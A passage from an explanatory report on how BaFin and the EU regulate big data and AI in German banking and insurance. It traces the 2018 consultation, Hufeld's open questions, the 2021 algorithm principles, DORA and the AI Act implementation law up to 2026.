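Most respondents were content with regulation that is technology-neutral (attached to what a firm does) and principle-based (setting aims but not methods), but they complained that applying the rules only to traditional institutions and insurers could distort competition. They suggested examining whether platforms should be liable as advisers when they target financial marketing at particular people. vzbv saw similar gaps from the consumer's side. It said that sellers of investments from the largely unregulated "grey market" were moving to Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, beyond BaFin's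 control, and that third parties outside financial supervision were calculating many of the scores that insurers and lenders use.

The government told the Bundestag that its approach was "same business, same risks, same rules". This principle works well for a platform that starts granting loans, but much less well for a cloud provider, whose business is quite different from that of the banks that depend on it.

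Applying the same rules to banks and technology companies would not give them the same access to data. Under PSD2, the EU's second payment services directive, other providers can obtain data from a customer's bank through defined interfaces if the customer agrees. One idea in the consultation was to open bigtech companies' data in a similar way. Insurers had a related interest in vehicle data, which they need for telematics tariffs. BVI worried about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. It wrote that even the best algorithm for investment advice cannot reach customers if they can speak to it only through another company's closed system, and it called for open global standards like those of the web.

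Wider access would weaken data monopolies, but it would also let more firms work out what a customer is willing to pay. vzbv already expected services with access to bank accounts to analyse customers' spending and offer them energy, telephone and insurance contracts. It warned against hidden sales channels that disadvantage consumers. One respondent instead wanted to ban all trading in data for profit.

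vzbv argued that customers can switch providers easily only if they can take with them what the provider has derived from their raw data, because the provider's advantage lies mainly in these results. In a paper on data sharing outside the consultation, the German banks' association, Bankenverband, instead wanted any duty to share data to cover only what the customer had provided, and companies to share derived data under separate contracts. Under such a duty, a careful driver could take her recorded trips to a new insurer but not the good score that her old insurer had calculated from them.

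### Which companies are too connected to fail?

When it published the 2018 report, BaFin warned that the financial system could come to depend on big data and AI companies outside the regulatory framework. A bigtech company might become systemically important by attracting many customers to its own financial services. It might also become important by selling data or algorithms to many banks, which could then all make the same mistake at once. BaFin compared this to the role of rating agencies.

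Respondents disagreed about whether to redefine systemic importance. Some told BaFin that new criteria would be premature and might impede innovation. They argued that it was unclear whether BDAI increased systemic risk, and that a growing number of companies might even make the system less dependent on individual banks and insurers. They wanted empirical proof that a risk could threaten institutions. AFME supported the existing approach, although it thought supervisors were best placed to notice new systemically important firms. Many other respondents wanted a new definition that gives more weight to how closely companies are connected and includes fintech and bigtech companies.

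Having more companies reduces dependence only if they do not rely on the same suppliers. BVI expected a new class of company that is "too connected to fail", alongside those that are too big to fail. It thought future crises were more likely to spread between different types of company, so regulating one type would achieve little. It proposed classifying companies by their place in the value chain (the series of firms that contribute to a product) as suppliers of data and technology, supervised financial firms, or companies such as Google Pay that deal directly with customers.

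BVI also warned that subcontracting can hide such connections. For example, 40 insurers might buy scores from five companies, eight insurers to each, and all five companies might rent computers from one cloud provider. A supervisor who counted only the insurers' direct contracts would see five medium-sized suppliers and miss the cloud provider, even though all 40 insurers would lose their scores if that provider failed. BVI therefore suggested analysing the network as a graph, including indirect links, and measuring how central each company is. It cautioned that such methods can easily produce misleading conclusions and need long-term testing.

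One respondent objected that credit risk models are closed systems within individual banks and cannot set off a chain reaction between banks. That is plausible for a model a bank built from its own data, but less so if many banks use the same purchased score in their models.

Capital buffers are the usual remedy for systemically important banks, but BVI doubted that capital surcharges would have much effect on the new business models, and other respondents considered buffers unsuitable for shocks such as the failure of an IT provider. Extra capital can cover a bank's losses, but it cannot restore an outside provider's service. Respondents preferred to make failures less likely. For instance, the authorities could extend the legal definition of critical infrastructure to hold suppliers of data, platforms and algorithms to the same minimum technical standards as banks.

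Respondents also questioned outsourcing rules under which the financial firm is the supervisor's only point of contact. They suggested that supervisors might oversee whole value chains instead of individual companies, an idea that Hufeld took up. Products could carry a digital signature naming every company involved. For each step in the chain, a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) could appoint a back-up company to take over if the original fails. In the example with 40 insurers, a back-up scoring company would be useless if it rented its computers from the same cloud provider. It would also need customers' data ready in advance, so another company would hold that data.

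## Which questions did BaFin say needed more work, and what followed?

In its summary, BaFin did not settle any of these disputes, evaluate the responses or rank its priorities. In the accompanying interview, Hufeld said several subject areas were emerging and BaFin would deal with them according to their urgency and significance, but he did not say which came first. The rest of the interview is the best guide to what he thought still needed work.

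### Hufeld's open questions

Hufeld was clear that any technology company offering regulated financial services must meet the same requirements as its competitors. He was less definite about companies that offer no regulated services but supply the market with cloud services, algorithms or scores. He told BaFin's interviewer that BaFin should not supervise such companies as a whole but needed a direct mandate over some of their activities and conduct, which he did not specify.

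For example, a cloud provider might store a bank's data and also stream films. BaFin clearly has an interest in how quickly the provider can restore the bank's data, but not in the films. It is harder to decide whether BaFin should have a say in how the provider tests software updates that affect both. Hufeld called the respondents' ideas for value chains interesting, including digital signatures and back-up companies, but he did not commit BaFin to any of them.

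Hufeld pointed out that firms could use the need to assess risk to justify collecting almost any data, although he had not seen this on the German market. He asked at what point a marginal improvement in risk assessment justifies collecting more data. Suppose a car insurer's forecasts of what a customer will cost are wrong by €60 a year on average, and a complete record of where each customer drives would reduce the error to €57. A supervisor cannot calculate whether that €3 improvement justifies collecting the record. Hufeld thought society had to decide where to draw the red lines.

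He also said that companies should not obtain consent by giving people the impression that they have no alternative, and that using financial data outside the financial market could do harm even when the consent was legally valid. His position was closer to vzbv's than to that of the respondents who held customers responsible for the data they hand over.

Hufeld left open how supervisors can examine AI models and what standards of documentation and explainability BaFin should set for them. Respondents had suggested code reviews, simulated attacks and checks of sample customer profiles, which Hufeld listed without adopting. He replied to those who called a duty to explain algorithms unreasonable by distinguishing transparency from explainability. Transparency, he said, means that people can understand the behaviour of the whole system, which Fraunhofer had told BaFin is often impossible. Explainability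 means identifying the key factors behind a specific decision, which is technically far easier.

The distinction does not determine how many factors a bank must name, or how sure it must be that they are the right ones.

Hufeld called blind trust in technology dangerous and said that people must be able to intervene in automated processes and switch them off. He did not want to wait for more research on human control, but he was more patient about standards and told the interviewer not to expect supervisors to "shoot from the hip". He said BaFin should first talk more with academia and industry and make sure that the industry developed best practices. Once it knew whether and how those worked, it could consider how far to turn them into standards.

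There is a good case for waiting for industry practice to develop before setting a standard. Had BaFin required a 90% match for local approximations in 2019, banks could have met it with a badly chosen set of test cases. But waiting also lets firms shape the standards they will have to meet. When Hufeld spoke of developing best practices, he named academia and industry as partners, but not the consumer organisations, which had the least confidence in what firms would disclose voluntarily.

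### What the government told parliament

BaFin also had few people to develop standards, because its innovation unit had only one full-time post for BDAI. In December 2018, twelve weeks before the summary came out, the government told the Bundestag that BaFin was not planning a circular on BDAI for banks or insurers. Banks generally did not have to contact BaFin before using BDAI.

The members of parliament also asked which parameters BaFin would use to judge whether BDAI endangered financial stability, and when it would decide whether to redefine systemic importance. The government replied that no such parameters were planned for the time being. It considered open-ended, long-term observation appropriate because the technology kept developing. It said that if the responses showed a need for action within BaFin's remit, BaFin would then act.

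Observation seems to be of little use without parameters. If 12 banks buy their credit scores from one supplier this year and 30 do next year, BaFin can report the increase, but it cannot judge whether 30 is too many until it has set a threshold.

### The principles of June 2021

BaFin first addressed approval, writing in April 2020 that it had no legal basis for approving algorithms in general and, as a supervisor, saw no need to. Internal models are an exception, but even there BaFin examines only whether a procedure suits its purpose. Opponents of approval had asked for this in the consultation, but BaFin would have reached the same answer without them because it lacked the legal basis.

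On 15 June 2021, exactly three years after the 2018 report, BaFin published principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making. It said it had used the report's findings and the outcome of the consultation as its starting point, but it did not say which responses had led to which principles.

BaFin described the 16-page paper as "preliminary ideas for minimum supervisory requirements", which firms could already use as guidance. Stricter existing rules take precedence. BaFin could not find a clear line between artificial intelligence and conventional statistics, so it aimed the principles mainly at algorithms that are complex, frequently recalibrated and highly automated.

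The paper gives the fullest answer to Hufeld's question about documentation. A firm should record why it chose a model and how it trained and validated it. If it chooses a complex model, it has to weigh the better predictions against the added complexity and give its reasons. For example, a bank would have to explain why it prefers a neural network that is right about 95 of 100 borrowers to a simple model that is right about 94. Someone who did not build the model should validate it, or at least check the validation, before the firm uses it. The firm must also decide in advance what will trigger a new validation, such as an economic shock.

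For highly risk-sensitive decisions, BaFin wanted firms to store the data they used for calibration and validation. This helps with the problem BVI raised, that a system changes as its data change. However, BaFin asked firms to keep the process understandable for audits only while they use the algorithm, and a customer may dispute a refusal after the bank has replaced the model that produced it.

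BaFin was much less specific about explainability. It told firms to consider how interpretable a model is but set no minimum. It also wanted results to be reproducible so that others could understand them "at least to a certain degree". Reproducing a decision gives only limited understanding of it, because an auditor can rerun the same application and get the same refusal without learning the reason.

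BaFin gave more detail on human intervention. It wrote that employees must make a real contribution and not merely approve every decision the algorithm makes. It suggested a series of thresholds but gave no numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an insurer's system automatically pays claims up to 20% above the usual amount for that kind of damage. Above 20%, an employee must approve the payment. Above 50%, the employee must also check the input data, in case somebody has typed €9,000 instead of €900. Above 100%, the insurer stops the process and examines the model itself. BaFin called this last step a "stopping rule", and it is the closest thing in the paper to Hufeld's off switch.

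One of BaFin's own examples adapts the four-eyes principle, which the 2018 report had proposed extending to automated processes. Two compliance employees used to compare each payment with sanctions lists, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. An algorithm now does the work of one of the first two. BaFin accepted this because an independent human assessment remains. But that independence seems fragile, because the second check may become a formality if the remaining employee sees the algorithm's result first and has found it correct 500 times in a row.

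BaFin did the least to answer Hufeld's question about the limits of data collection. It told firms to use data of sufficient quality and quantity and to comply with data protection law. In an example about telematics tariffs, it wanted a car insurer to let people see customers' speed and location data only if they needed it. It did not discuss whether the insurer needed the location data at all.

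### Machine learning in risk models

A month later BaFin opened another consultation, this time with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. BaFin and the Bundesbank's *Machine learning in risk models* (2021) covers internal models (Pillar 1) and the models firms use in their own risk management (Pillar 2). The two authorities cited the 2018 report and the summary among earlier work on the subject, a looser connection than BaFin claimed for the principles. They left out consumer protection and ethics, and therefore most of what vzbv had written about.

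They did not try to define machine learning. Instead, supervisors would look at a model's characteristics and inspect it more closely the more pronounced these were. In their example, two banks estimate how likely borrowers are to default. One uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with a few variables, while the other uses a neural network with many variables, some from unstructured data such as text. Supervisors would pay more attention to the neural network, and more still if the bank relied heavily on its output.

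In the paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank also changed the meaning of "black box" from a model that lacks explainability, as in the 2018 report, to one that lacks transparency in Hufeld's sense, meaning that no simple formula can describe how it works. In a later article on explainability, BaFin wrote that better predictions may justify this lack of transparency, although it can increase the risk of errors in the model. BaFin had not necessarily abandoned its earlier refusal to accept black boxes, because a model can be a black box in the new sense but not in the old one.

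BaFin and the Bundesbank published the results in February 2022 as *Machine learning in risk models*. Respondents reported a few uses of machine learning in Pillar 1 models, whereas respondents in 2018 had reported none. Firms more often used it to challenge the results of a conventional model. Respondents largely agreed that the existing rules were sufficient, as most had in 2018.

Respondents were as divided on explainability as before. One thought that methods for explaining AI solve the black box problem, while another thought they do not fundamentally solve it. The majority wanted to explain only the final output, not every intermediate step. Respondents also thought it was too early for supervisory standards on explanation methods because these were developing so quickly. So by the industry's account, the condition that Hufeld had set for standards in 2019 was still not met.

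There had also been little progress in the dispute over model changes. Respondents asked for a sharper definition and faster approval, and some proposed that retraining a model should not count as a change, even if the firm adjusts the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network). Taken literally, this would let a bank rebuild much of a model without reporting it. BaFin and the Bundesbank answered that a firm should justify frequent retraining and match the schedule to how the model is used. This shift is sensible, because if a bank cannot show why it needs monthly updates, the supervisor does not have to classify each one. Insurers did not expect to retrain risk models more often than conventional ones, so the problem may also be rarer than it looked in 2018.

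The two authorities concluded that explainability and adaptivity needed further discussion. BaFin meanwhile looked at how banks use algorithms in lending, and reported in July 2023 that banks do not tell customers when they use machine learning to process a loan application. Customers who do not know a model was involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation of it.

### The position in late 2026

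Much of what followed came from EU law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage IT risks. BaFin explained how these rules apply to AI in *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, a 38-page guide dated 18 December 2025. The guide covers AI systems from development and testing through operation to retirement, and discusses cloud-based AI separately.

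The guide is not binding, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026). BaFin expects firms to include AI systems, including large language models, in the governance, testing and supplier management they already need. Respondents in 2018 had asked for this kind of help with existing rules. But the guide is about technological risk, and a bank with a secure, thoroughly tested system can still be unable to explain to an applicant why it refused her.

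BaFin's legal powers over AI grew on 29 July 2026, when Germany's law implementing the EU's AI Act came into force. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes BaFin the market surveillance authority for AI systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity, if a company it supervises markets or uses them. This includes systems at banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly. The Federal Network Agency is the authority for most other systems and also receives complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

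The law divides supervision of some firms between two authorities. BaFin is responsible for a bank's credit-scoring system, while the Federal Network Agency is responsible for the bank's software for sorting job applications. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the banking associations' joint body, had raised this split in its letter about the bill, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). Insurance brokers are also outside BaFin's part of the law. That matters because most of the insurtechs BaFin knew so little about in 2018 were brokers or IT suppliers. BaFin can examine a purchased scoring system through the bank that uses it, but the law does not give BaFin the general mandate over suppliers' activities that Hufeld had in mind.

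The AI Act treats two financial uses as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. People overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for its main elements. These requirements resemble Hufeld's off switch and his idea of explainability, but they are EU rules, and BaFin has not attributed them to its consultation. Car insurance is not on the list, so a telematics tariff is not high-risk merely because an algorithm sets the price.

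In its bill for the German law, the government told the Bundestag that the AI Act would generally apply from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for credit scoring and for life and health insurance may apply later, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest.

DORA comes closer to Hufeld's mandate over unsupervised companies. It allows the European supervisory authorities to designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The authorities consider how a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. The government did not have parameters of this sort in 2018, although these concern technology suppliers in general, not AI specifically. The authorities published their first list in November 2025, naming 19 companies, including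 the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations, but banks and insurers remain responsible for what they outsource.

| Question | BaFin's position in 2019 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Which activities of unsupervised companies need a direct mandate? | Some activities, but not whole companies | EU oversight of critical technology suppliers under DORA |
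| Which data do firms need to assess risk? | Open; society should set limits | Principles on data quality and protection in 2021, but no limit on collection |
| How can supervisors examine AI models? | More dialogue first | No general approval; risk-based checks; market surveillance under the AI Act since July 2026 |
| What must firms document and explain? | Key factors behind a decision; detailed standards later | Documentation principles in 2021; explanation rules for high-risk uses in the AI Act |
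| When does a self-learning model count as changed? | Open | Further discussion needed, according to BaFin and the Bundesbank in 2022 |
| When does a technology company become systemically important? | Long-term observation | DORA criteria for critical suppliers |
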